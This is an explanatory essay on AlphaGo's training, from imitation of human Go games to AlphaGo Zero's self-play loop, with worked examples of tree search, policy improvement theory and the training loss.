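# Learning from self-generated play instead of human games: the AlphaGo Zero training loop and its dependence on human data

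## What did AlphaGo learn from human games?

AlphaGo is a computer program that DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, built to play the board game Go. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil, becoming the first program to defeat a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a neural network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) presented AlphaGo Zero, which received no human games, started from random moves and became stronger than every earlier version. Whether that success makes human data dispensable depends a good deal on what the human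 games contributed to the first program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. Both see the whole board, chance plays no part, and the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with roughly 35 and 80 in chess. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) puts the number of possible positions at 10¹⁷⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer can follow every line of play to its end. Silver and Hassabis (2016) explain in *AlphaGo* that the key to the program was shrinking the search to a manageable size.

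### Policy, value and search

A program can shrink the search by considering fewer moves in each position. It needs a policy to do this, a rule that gives each possible move a probability. The program can also stop searching before the game ends, but it then needs a value, an estimate of the expected result from a position for the player to move, on a scale from -1 (loss) to +1 (win). With a good value, the program can evaluate a position twenty moves ahead without playing out the remaining hundred moves.

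Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses these estimates to choose a move. The program builds a tree with the current position at its root and possible continuations as its branches. It runs many simulations, each of which follows a path of moves to the edge of the existing tree. The program then estimates who is winning at that point and passes the estimate back to every move along the path. It runs more simulations through moves with good results, so the tree grows deeper along promising lines than elsewhere. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most.

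Older Go programs got their estimates from rollouts, in which they played the game to its end with fast, crude moves and recorded the winner. A move that no simulation has tried has no results, so the search relies on the prior when selecting which untried moves to explore. The prior is the probability that the policy gives a move before any search.

A neural network can learn policies and values from human demonstrations or from self-play. In imitation learning, the network trains on records of human moves and learns to give those moves a high probability. In self-play, the program learns from games against itself or its earlier versions. Imitation can use existing records, but it trains the network to predict what people play, which may not be what wins. Self-play trains the program directly to win, but a program that starts out weak has only weak games to learn from.

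The strongest programs before AlphaGo combined MCTS with policies that predicted human moves, and they played at a strong amateur level. Their policies were simple weighted sums of board features. DeepMind replaced these with deep neural networks and added a learned value function, which had long seemed infeasible for Go.

### How DeepMind trained the 2016 program

AlphaGo's training started with imitation of human moves. The data was 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on the KGS Go Server, an online Go site, by players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the upper end of the server's scale. The 2016 paper calls these players experts, while the AlphaGo Zero paper calls the same collection amateur games. The network had 13 layers and received each position as a stack of 19-by-19 grids. Some grids marked the stones, and others held facts that a programmer had chosen to compute in advance, such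 as how many stones a move would capture or whether a ladder (a running chase across the board) would succeed. At each training step, DeepMind adjusted the network to make the move the human had played slightly more probable. The adjustment was the same whether that player went on to win or lose.

After about three weeks of training, the imitation policy predicted the human move in 57.0% of positions that DeepMind had held back for testing, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. The 57.0% figure, which people usually quote, comes from a larger network than the one that played the matches, and Silver and colleagues averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. The match network scored 55.4% but was chosen for its speed. It took about 5 milliseconds per position, while the larger network with averaging took about 55. The larger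 network won 69% of games against the match network without search, but only 5% inside AlphaGo's search, where slower evaluation means fewer positions examined.

At equal speed, better prediction of human moves helped. DeepMind also trained a version of the match network on only four of the 48 input grids. That version ran just as fast but predicted 47.6% of human moves, and it won only 15% of its games when it replaced the match network in the search. It also had less information about the board, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, but it suggests that eight percentage points of accuracy made a large difference to playing strength.

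DeepMind also used human games to train a second, much cruder policy for rollouts, which need moves almost instantly. This rollout policy was a simple model of small stone patterns, fitted to 8 million positions from human games on Tygem, another Go server. It predicted the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

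The next stage used self-play instead of human games. Silver and Hassabis wrote in 2016 that the goal was "to beat the best human players, not just mimic them." DeepMind copied the imitation policy and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it wouldn't adapt too closely to one opponent. It was trained with a policy gradient, which used only the final result of each game. The update raised the probability of the network's moves if it won and lowered it if it lost. This also lowered the probability of good moves in lost games, but such errors tend to cancel over many games. DeepMind ran 10,000 batches of 128 games, or about 1.3 million games, in a single day. The refined policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy. It also won 85% against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move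 while the refined policy ran none.

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's value network, which predicts the winner from a board position, on human games, but it generalised poorly. Consecutive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the 29.4 million positions contained only 160,000 separate outcomes, and the network memorised them. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

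DeepMind therefore generated over 30 million games and took one position from each. The imitation policy chose the opening moves, the next move was completely random, and the refined policy played both sides from there to the end. With these positions, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing, so the network had nearly stopped memorising. Self-play offered a practically unlimited supply of independent results in 2016, but human games can also teach a network to predict results. The AlphaGo Zero team later trained a network of a newer design on the same KGS games, gave result prediction a very low weight relative to move prediction, and reached an error of 0.185 on new games.

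The search then combined these parts. When a simulation reached a new position worth adding to the tree, the imitation policy supplied the priors for the moves there. The program evaluated the position with both the value network and a rollout to the end of the game, then averaged the two results. On the way down the tree, each simulation picked the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus. The bonus was larger for moves with a high prior and shrank as a move was visited more often, so the choice depended less on the policy and more on the average results as the search went on.

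DeepMind ran an internal tournament in which it removed one part of the program at a time, and the results show how much the prior mattered. Replacing the policy network with a simple pattern-based policy lowered the program's rating by about 800 points on the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Removing rollouts lowered the rating by about 700 points, and removing the value network lowered it by under 500.

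### Why the weaker policy guided the search better

That search did not use the refined policy, although this was DeepMind's strongest policy and had taken another day to train. The refined policy contributed to the finished program only by generating games for the value network. The search still took its priors from the imitation policy, which lost to the refined policy more than four times out of five.

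Silver and colleagues deliberately chose the imitation policy over the stronger policy refined by reinforcement learning (training by reward, here the policy gradient). They report that the imitation policy "performed better in AlphaGo", "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best move.

Suppose a position has four sensible moves. The imitation policy gives them probabilities of 40, 25, 20 and 10 percent, because different people would play different ones. The refined policy gives 94 percent to one move and 2 percent to each of the others. If that move is usually the best, the refined policy will do well without search. DeepMind's head-to-head test also favoured concentrated probabilities. Each policy drew its moves at random according to its own probabilities, so a policy that spread them out would often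 play its third choice.

During a search, however, the program can find out which of the four moves is best, provided that it tries them. A move with a prior of 20 percent gets tried early. A move with a prior of 2 percent may not be tried until hundreds of simulations have gone to the favourite, and if the favourite has a hidden flaw, the program may run out of time before it seriously examines an alternative. When a policy guides a search instead of choosing moves by itself, it mostly needs to give the best move a high enough prior to be tried, rather than rank it first.

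The explanation is plausible, but the paper offers little evidence for it and qualifies it with "presumably". The figure of more than 80% is for play without search. The paper gives no win rate for the two policies when each supplies the search priors, and every AlphaGo variant in its tournament tables that has a policy network uses the imitation policy. Another possible cause is that the search settings suited the imitation policy better. One could test this by flattening the refined policy's probabilities and trying it again as a prior, but the paper reports no such trial.

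By contrast, a value network trained on the refined policy's games performed better in AlphaGo than one trained on the imitation policy's games. Human records were therefore most useful for proposing moves, while self-play was more useful for evaluating the resulting positions.

If the paper's explanation is right, the human games were useful for their variety as much as their quality. To predict thousands of people with different habits, a network has to spread its probabilities over the moves that any of them might choose. In principle, any training process that keeps giving probability to several good moves could serve the same purpose without human games, but the policy gradient used in 2016 apparently did not do this.

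### From AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero

The name AlphaGo covers several programs, which people often mix up. Silver and colleagues distinguish the versions by the opponents they faced. AlphaGo Fan is the 2016 program that had beaten Fan Hui. AlphaGo Lee defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games against top professionals in January 2017, and AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017. The table lists the hardware each version used to play, not to train. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

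| Version | Use of human games | Input features | Rollouts | Hardware in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Training of the policy network and the rollout policy | Stones plus handcrafted features | Yes | 176 GPUs, many machines |
| AlphaGo Lee | Similar to AlphaGo Fan | Stones plus handcrafted features | Yes | 48 TPUs, many machines |
| AlphaGo Master | Starting point for training | Same handcrafted features as AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 4 TPUs, one machine |
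| AlphaGo Zero | None | Stones now and over the last few moves, and whose turn it is | No | 4 TPUs, one machine |

AlphaGo Zero also merged the policy and value networks into a single network with two outputs. AlphaGo Master already had that design, along with the same learning algorithm and basic search, so it is much more similar to AlphaGo Zero than its initial training on human games would suggest.

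DeepMind moved away from human data more gradually than the two papers' titles suggest. AlphaGo Fan's value network learned from games that the refined policy played without search. For AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind trained the value network on fast games played by the complete program, including search and the value network, and repeated this several times. A better value network made the program stronger, and the stronger program played better games for training the next value network. The AlphaGo Zero team calls this an initial step towards its own algorithm, which also trains the policy from such games.

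### The case for dropping human games

Silver and colleagues begin the AlphaGo Zero paper by explaining why they removed human games, even though these had worked so well. They argue that expert data is often expensive or unreliable, and for some problems does not exist. Even reliable data "may impose a ceiling on the performance" of a system that learns to reproduce expert decisions. A system that learns from its own experience can in principle exceed human ability and work in fields with no experts to copy. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, repeat the points about cost, reliability and availability, and name protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials as problems that similar techniques might apply to.

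Most of these reasons have little to do with Go. Records of Go games were plentiful, and DeepMind had 160,000 from strong players. The cost and scarcity of human data are reasons to want a method that works elsewhere. Go was a convenient place to develop one because its rules determine who has won without an expert's opinion.

The argument that human data puts a ceiling on performance is the only one that bears directly on Go, and also the most contestable. The AlphaGo Zero paper supports it by citing a 1980s book on expert systems, which are programs that encode specialists' knowledge. The claim is easiest to accept for a system that only imitates. But AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee also used self-play to train their value networks and search that could overrule the policy, and they beat players far stronger than those whose games they had started from.

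If human games did hold AlphaGo back, they probably did so through the prior. A move that strong amateurs almost never play starts with a tiny probability, so the search may stop before exploring it enough. The search could still find such moves, because the bonus for a high prior shrinks with every visit. AlphaGo Lee, which was initially trained on human games, played Move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. Hassabis describes the move as so unconventional that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but it proved decisive about a hundred moves later.

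## How does tree search turn a policy into a better one?

Without human games, AlphaGo Zero had to learn its prior move probabilities from its own searches. That can only work if a search returns better probabilities than the network supplied. A policy-improvement operator is a procedure that takes a policy and returns one with a higher expected result. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's tree search as a powerful policy-improvement operator because it usually picks much stronger moves than the network does alone.

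### One search in AlphaGo Zero

For every legal move a in a position s, the program stores a prior P(s,a), a visit count N(s,a) and an average result Q(s,a). The prior comes from the network and stays fixed during the search, while the other two start at zero. Each simulation starts at the root and repeatedly selects the move with the highest Q + U, where

U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

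The sum runs over all moves b in that position, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. U is the same kind of bonus that AlphaGo Fan used, and it shrinks with each visit to the move. Visits to other moves increase the square root, so the bonus of a rarely visited move slowly grows.

When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it once. The network returns priors for the moves there and a value v for the position. The program then goes back up the path, adds one to each visit count and sets each Q to the average of all evaluations below that move. The sign of v flips at every level, because a good position for one player is equally bad for the other.

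In self-play, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then turned the visit counts at the root into the search policy:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

When the temperature τ is 1, a move's probability is its share of the visits, and as τ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most visited move. The program used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each self-play game, to get varied positions, and a temperature close to zero after that. Visit counts are more reliable than Q, a move's average value, because a high average may come from a single mistakenly high evaluation, whereas a move collects many visits only if its average stays high.

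AlphaGo Zero also mixed noise into the priors at the root during self-play. Three quarters of each prior came from the network and one quarter from a random draw that favours a few moves. Any legal move could therefore be tried, but the search could still reject bad ones.

### An example with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that every evaluation is 0 below A, 0.4 below B and -0.2 below C, from the point of view of the player choosing the move. We also set c to 1, leave out the noise and give unvisited moves a Q of 0. In the first simulation, all three scores are zero because no move has any visits, so we use the prior to break the tie.

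| Simulation | Q + U for A | Q + U for B | Q + U for C | Move chosen | Visits to A, B, C | Expected value at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.200 | B | 1, 1, 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.354 | 0.612 | 0.283 | B | 1, 2, 0 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.346 | B | 1, 3, 0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.400 | B | 1, 4, 0 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.559 | 0.534 | 0.447 | A | 2, 4, 0 | 0.27 |
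| 7 | 0.408 | 0.547 | 0.490 | B | 2, 5, 0 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.441 | 0.532 | 0.529 | B | 2, 6, 0 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.471 | 0.521 | 0.566 | C | 2, 6, 1 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.529 | 0.100 | B | 2, 7, 1 | 0.26 |

The network gave A the highest prior probability, but B gets a good evaluation in the second simulation and receives most of the visits from then on. The search returns to A in the sixth simulation, after four visits in a row have reduced B's exploration bonus. C is first visited in the ninth simulation, and its poor evaluation leaves it well behind.

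A player who draws moves from the prior has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (-0.2) = 0.08. After ten simulations, the search policy gives the three moves probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which raises the expected value to 0.26. A temperature of 0.5 would square the visit counts and raise the expected value to 0.36. With a temperature near zero, the player would always choose B, for an expected value of 0.4.

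After a single simulation, however, all the weight is on A and the expected value is 0, which is lower than under the prior. So a small search can make the policy worse even when every evaluation is correct. The expected value also rises unevenly, reaching 0.32 after five simulations but dropping to 0.24 after nine, because the program has spent visits checking A and C, and those visits add to the weight on both moves.

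The formula can also be used to calculate how long a low prior can keep the search from trying a move. An unvisited move with a prior of 0.02 has a bonus of 0.02 × √N after N simulations, which matches B's average of 0.4 after 400 simulations. With a prior of 0.002, this takes 40,000 simulations, far more than the 1,600 that AlphaGo Zero ran in self-play.

### Why looking ahead improves a policy

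The general argument goes back to Ronald Howard's 1960 book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes*, which Silver and colleagues cite. For an old policy, v(s) is the expected result from position s, and q(s,a) is the expected result of playing move a in s and then following the old policy for the rest of the game. Suppose that in every position, the average of q(s,a), weighted by a new policy's move probabilities, is at least v(s). Then, by the policy improvement theorem, a player who follows the new policy throughout the game will do at least as well as the old policy from every position.

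To see why, suppose the player uses the new policy for one move and then returns to the old one. By assumption, the expected result is no worse than under the old policy throughout. The same assumption holds in whatever position the first move leads to, so using the new policy for the second move as well can't lower the expected result. Repeating this step to the end of the game replaces the old policy completely without lowering the expected result.

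A program can satisfy the assumption by calculating q for every legal move and choosing the move with the highest q. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds when the program looks ahead using the true values of the policy being improved. The guarantee does not cover lookahead from an arbitrary value estimate.

AlphaGo Zero has only estimates of the moves' values. Suppose the network is wrong about B, and the move is really worth -0.4. The search still gives B 70% of the probability. The prior's true expected value is then -0.16 and the search policy's is -0.30, so the search has made the policy worse. Small errors do much less harm. With the original true values, B leads A by 0.4, so the two estimates would have to be off by, say, 0.2 each in opposite directions before A looked as good as B. The estimates therefore don't need to be exact, but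 their errors must be small compared with the real differences between moves.

Tree search also requires knowing which position each move leads to. AlphaGo Zero gets this from the rules of Go, but MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learns its own model of how moves change the game. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested planning with this kind of model. In two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, planning with enough simulations beat the policy prior alone. In the Atari video game Breakout, more simulations helped, but planning never outperformed the policy prior.

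The theorem also assumes that the environment, including the opponent, stays fixed. In self-play the opponent improves too, so a policy that does better against its predecessor might not do better against every opponent. Silver and colleagues note that methods based on policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, extend naturally to two-player games. AlphaGo Zero still fits the theory only loosely, because its value network learns from games played by the program with search, which plays better than the policy that supplies the priors, and because each Q averages over many continuations that the search selected.

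### Rollouts in backgammon

Two decades before AlphaGo Zero, Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, tested a single step of policy improvement in a form much closer to the theorem. Their program tried each legal move in a backgammon position, then played the game to the end many times with different dice rolls, using an existing player, the base player, to move for both sides. It then chose the move with the best average result.

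This took a lot of computing. A backgammon position offers about 20 legal moves, and the best candidates often differ by only 0.01 points, so separating them takes 10,000 or more games per move. The program saved time by dropping moves that clearly fell behind, but it still needed about a million base-player decisions to choose one move. Tesauro and Galperin ran it on IBM supercomputers, typically with 16 to 32 processors.

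The measure of each player was its average loss per decision on about 800 test positions, in points per game compared with the best move. The correct answers came from long rollouts by TD-Gammon, Tesauro's strong self-taught backgammon network. The three simple networks in the table had learned from expert data, and the two larger ones from self-play. The larger networks were too slow to play each rollout to the end of the game, so their rollouts stopped after 11 or 7 steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached.

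| Base player | Loss alone | Loss with rollouts | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 |
| Simple network | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 |
| Same network with added noise | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 |
| Simple network with extra features | 0.0291 | 0.00749 | 3.9 |
| Small self-taught network | 0.0152 | 0.00318 | 4.8 |
| TD-Gammon | 0.0120 | 0.00181 | 6.6 |

Rollouts improved every player, including the random one. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 per decision, so the last two programs may have been better than any human. They warned that the TD-Gammon result was somewhat suspect, because the same network had produced the answers used to grade it.

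The random player with rollouts was still more than three times as bad as the simple network without them. One step of improvement can leave a policy weak, so a program that starts from random moves needs many steps. To repeat the improvement, Tesauro and Galperin suggested training the base player on the results of its own rollouts.

The size of the gains surprised them, since the theory predicted improvement but not how much. They also noticed a rough trend towards larger reduction factors for stronger base players. One exception was the noisy network, which gained more than the better network it came from. The rollouts in the last two rows were also of a different type.

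### Lookahead as a step of Newton's method

Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, offers an explanation for gains of this size. He interprets one step of lookahead as one step of Newton's method, a standard way of solving an equation. Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent line at the current guess, solves the equation for that line, and uses the solution as the next guess. Close to the true solution, each step roughly squares the error, which makes a small error much smaller.

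In this case the equation is Bellman's, in which the value of a position under best play equals the highest total a player can get by adding the immediate reward for a move to the value of the position it leads to. Fixing a policy gives a simpler, linear equation whose solution is the value of that policy. When a program looks one step ahead from an estimated value, it picks the policy whose line touches the Bellman curve at that estimate. The value of this policy is exactly the result of one step of Newton's method from the estimate.

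Bertsekas demonstrates this on a simple control problem, shown here with all its constants set to 1. At each step, a controller starts with a number x, chooses an adjustment u, incurs a penalty of x² + u², and continues from x + u. The lowest possible total penalty is about 1.618x². If the controller wrongly estimates this minimum at 3x², nearly twice the true figure, and uses that estimate to look one step ahead when choosing each adjustment, its total penalty is 1.667x², only 3% above the minimum. Looking two steps ahead reduces the total to 1.619x².

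This works only if the first estimate is close enough for Newton's method to converge. Longer lookahead allows a worse first estimate, because the earlier steps make it more accurate before the final one. Bertsekas notes that in a finite problem where later rewards count for less, a long enough lookahead gives an optimal policy however bad the estimate is, but no program can look that far ahead from the opening of a game of Go.

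Games fit the theory less well than control problems do. Bertsekas says that his discussion of stability may not be meaningful for games, and that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that plays Go, chess and shogi, would match his framework better if it faced a fixed opponent with predictable moves. He also claims that the Newton step is the main source of a program's strength and that training plays a secondary role. This is hard to accept for Go, because AlphaGo Zero had the same search procedure at the start of training, when it still played at random. The theory explains why lookahead adds so much to a good estimate, but the program still has to obtain that estimate.

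### Visit counts as the solution to an optimisation problem

The theorem covers a program that picks the best move by exact values. AlphaGo Zero does something different when it turns visit counts into probabilities, and its designers had put the selection formula together by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what those visit counts approximate. They showed that the counts track the probabilities y that maximise

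Σ q(a) · y(a) - λ · Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / y(a))

The first sum is the expected value of the policy y according to the search's estimates q. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far y has moved from the prior P and is zero only when the two are equal. The search policy is therefore a compromise between choosing moves with high estimates and staying close to the network's prior. The divergence becomes infinite if y gives no probability to a move that the prior allows, so the exact solution never rules out such a move.

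The weight λ equals c · √N / (|A| + N), where N is the number of simulations and |A| the number of legal moves. Once the simulations far outnumber the moves, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, and the policy depends more on the search results and less on the prior. Grill and colleagues proved that each simulation adds a visit to the move for which an extra visit would raise this objective fastest. The program therefore moves towards the solution one visit at a time, although its designers did not intend this.

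The exact solution is y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α - q(a)), with α chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. In the three-move example, λ is about 0.24 after ten simulations, and the solution gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.24, 0.69 and 0.07. The visit shares were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and both policies have an expected value of about 0.26.

The objective also gives a short proof of improvement. The prior is a candidate for y with zero penalty. The best candidate must therefore score at least as high as the prior after its own penalty is subtracted, so its expected value can't be lower. This holds only if the estimates q are right for every move, including moves the search hasn't visited.

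After one simulation in the example, all three estimates are 0, so the exact solution is the prior, with an expected value of 0.08. The visit distribution puts all its weight on move A, for an expected value of 0. The loss at small budgets thus comes from rounding, since one visit can't be divided among three moves. If the exact solution stayed fixed during the search, the gap between it and the visit distribution would be at most (|A| - 1) / (|A| + N) for any move, where |A| is the number of possible actions and N is the number of simulations. This assumes one visit is added to each count to avoid dividing by zero. With Go's 362 possible actions (361 points and a pass), the limit is 0.18 after 1,600 simulations but 0.96 after 16, close to the largest possible gap of 1.

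Grill and colleagues then tested whether a program would learn better by using the exact solution instead of visit counts. In a scaled-down MuZero, they used it as the training target and for choosing moves inside and outside the search. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the new version learned faster and reached much higher scores with 5 simulations per move, but the two versions performed about equally well with 24 or more. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from the better training target. At 50, the small remaining gain came from using the exact solution inside the search. The Ms. Pac-Man comparison is more convincing because they had tuned the settings for the original MuZero on that game. A simulated running robot with 30 discretised actions showed a similar pattern. They expected the gains to carry over to AlphaGo Zero because it uses the same search,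 but they did not test board games.

### Improvement from a few simulations

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, looked for a search that keeps its guarantee of policy improvement however few simulations it runs. They began with an example in which searching only the most probable moves makes the policy worse. Three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values of 0, 0 and 1. A program with two simulations tries the first two, finds that both are worth 0 and plays one of them, whereas drawing a move from the prior would have given an expected value of 0.2.

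The program chooses which moves to examine by drawing them at random from the policy. For each move, it takes the logarithm of the prior and adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail. Picking the move with the highest total is equivalent to drawing one move from the policy, and picking the n highest is equivalent to drawing n moves without repeats. The program evaluates these n moves, adds to each total a term that increases with the move's value, and plays the move with the highest new total.

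The move that the policy alone would have played with the same random numbers is always among the n moves examined, because it starts with the highest total. Another move can replace it only by having a higher value, so the final choice is never worse than the policy's own draw if the evaluations are correct. In the example above, two draws without repeats include the winning move 49% of the time, so the expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.49 if the evaluations are weighted heavily enough.

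Real evaluations are noisy, so with a larger budget the program evaluates each candidate several times. With 200 simulations, for instance, it might draw 16 moves and run four rounds of about 50 simulations each, dropping the worse half after every round. AlphaZero's selection formula comes from problems like choosing between slot machines when each play costs money. In a search, trying a bad move just takes time, and only the move chosen at the end matters. Danihelka and colleagues also criticised the noise added at AlphaZero's root because it can make an already optimal policy worse.

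They also changed the training target. The program gives each unvisited move the policy's average value, so that the search counts neither for nor against it. It then raises the probabilities of visited moves that did better than this average and lowers those of moves that did worse. After one simulation in the three-move example, A has a value of 0, below the average of 0.08, so A loses probability and B and C gain it in equal proportion. With the paper's recommended constants, A would fall from 50% to about 2%, and the expected value would rise from 0.08 to about 0.16. The visit counts had made the policy worse after the same single evaluation. In practice the program has to estimate the average, so the guarantee of improvement also depends on accurate values.

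Danihelka and colleagues trained MuZero with and without the new search on a 9 by 9 Go board. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero, which uses the new search, learned reliably with 2. Both used 800 simulations when tested, so the difference came from what they had learned in training. The Go results come from only two training runs per setting. In Ms. Pac-Man, with ten runs, ordinary MuZero failed with 4 or fewer simulations, and Gumbel MuZero learned with 2.

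With more simulations per move, the advantage mostly disappeared. At 400 simulations on the full Go board, Gumbel MuZero matched or slightly exceeded the original, and the chess results were similar. This fits the rounding explanation and suggests that AlphaGo Zero lost little by using visit counts with 1,600 simulations. The guarantee matters most to people who have less computing power than DeepMind, or whose problems have far more possible actions than simulations.

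Later work has mostly built on the Gumbel search. *MiniZero* (2023) proposes starting training with 2 simulations per move and raising the number to 200 by the end, on the view that deeper searches still help. In its example, the total budget over 300 rounds of training is the same as with a constant 16 simulations per move. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) still favours the Gumbel version over AlphaZero because AlphaZero lacks guaranteed improvement at small budgets. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) treats the way a search shifts probability towards better moves as a swappable component, and sets up a comparison of six agents on chess and 9 by 9 Go at several simulation budgets. The agents include AlphaZero's original formula and Gumbel variants.

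### How much search added to AlphaGo Zero

Silver and colleagues measured the effect of search on the finished program, which had a network of 40 residual blocks (groups of layers with shortcut connections) and had trained for 40 days. They entered two versions in a tournament. The version that used the full search, with five seconds per move, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the version that played the raw network's highest-probability move reached 3,055.

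Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000, which no direct match could confirm. Even without search, the raw network was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which used search and had a rating of 3,144.

The figure overstates what the network could learn from a single search in training. At the speed of self-play, five seconds allows about 20,000 simulations, while the searches that produced the training targets used 1,600. The tournament also compares complete games, in which small advantages on each move add up, so a search that improves each choice only modestly can still produce a very large difference in rating.

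Go may also reward search more than other games do. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), which introduced MuZero, tested one trained network for Go and one for Ms. Pac-Man with different numbers of simulations. Longer searches improved play in both games, but by much more in Go. In Ms. Pac-Man, the policy with search outperformed the raw network throughout training, so search results could still improve the network even after it had trained on many earlier ones.

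## How does the network learn from the search, and what keeps the loop improving?

A search improves the move probabilities in one position, but its results would otherwise be lost when the game ends. AlphaGo Zero preserves them by training the network to give, in a single evaluation, the probabilities that the search took 1,600 simulations to compute. The trained network then supplies the priors and values for new searches, which should return still better probabilities because they start from better estimates.

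### The loss function

For every position in a self-play game, the program stores the search policy π and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and -1 if that player lost. The network sees only the position and computes move probabilities p and a value v. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss

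l = (z - v)² - π · log p + c · ‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value. Suppose the player to move wins 70% of games from a certain kind of position. No single v can match both +1 and -1, and the average squared error is lowest when v equals the average result, 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4. The network therefore learns an expected result even though it is trained only on wins and losses. At v = 0.4 the average error is still 0.84, because a single game is a noisy measure of a position. This is one reason the program needs millions of games.

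The second term, the cross-entropy, trains the policy. It multiplies the search probability of each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. In the earlier three-move example, the network gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and ten simulations changed these to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The cross-entropy is then 1.14. It falls to its minimum of 0.80 when the network's probabilities equal those of the search.

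The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by c, which DeepMind set to 0.0001. This keeps the parameters small and makes it harder for the network to memorise individual games. Silver and colleagues gave the value and policy terms equal weight.

### Search targets and human moves

The network gives each move a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The gradient of the policy term with respect to a move's logit is p(a) - π(a), the network's probability minus the target. Training therefore raises the logit when the network's probability is below the target and lowers it when the probability is above. The same formula applies when the target is a human move, which gets a target probability of 1 while all other moves get 0.

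| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Search target | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient with the search target | 0.3 | -0.4 | 0.1 |
| Target when a human played A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient with the human target | -0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability after one step towards the search target | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Probability after one step towards the human move | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

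The last two rows subtract the whole gradient from the logits, a much larger step than real training takes. If the three moves have values of 0, 0.4 and -0.2, the policy's expected value starts at 0.08. It rises to 0.14 after the step towards the search target and falls to 0.05 after the step towards the human move. The human target doesn't depend on A's value, so the gradient would be the same if A were a forced loss.

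Human targets can also be better than search targets. If the human had played B, the gradient would have been (0.5, -0.7, 0.2), which pushes the network towards the best move more strongly than the search target did. Over many games, individual choices average out, so imitation stops improving the policy once it matches how often people play each move. The search target keeps changing as the network improves, but its quality is limited by the evaluations used in the search.

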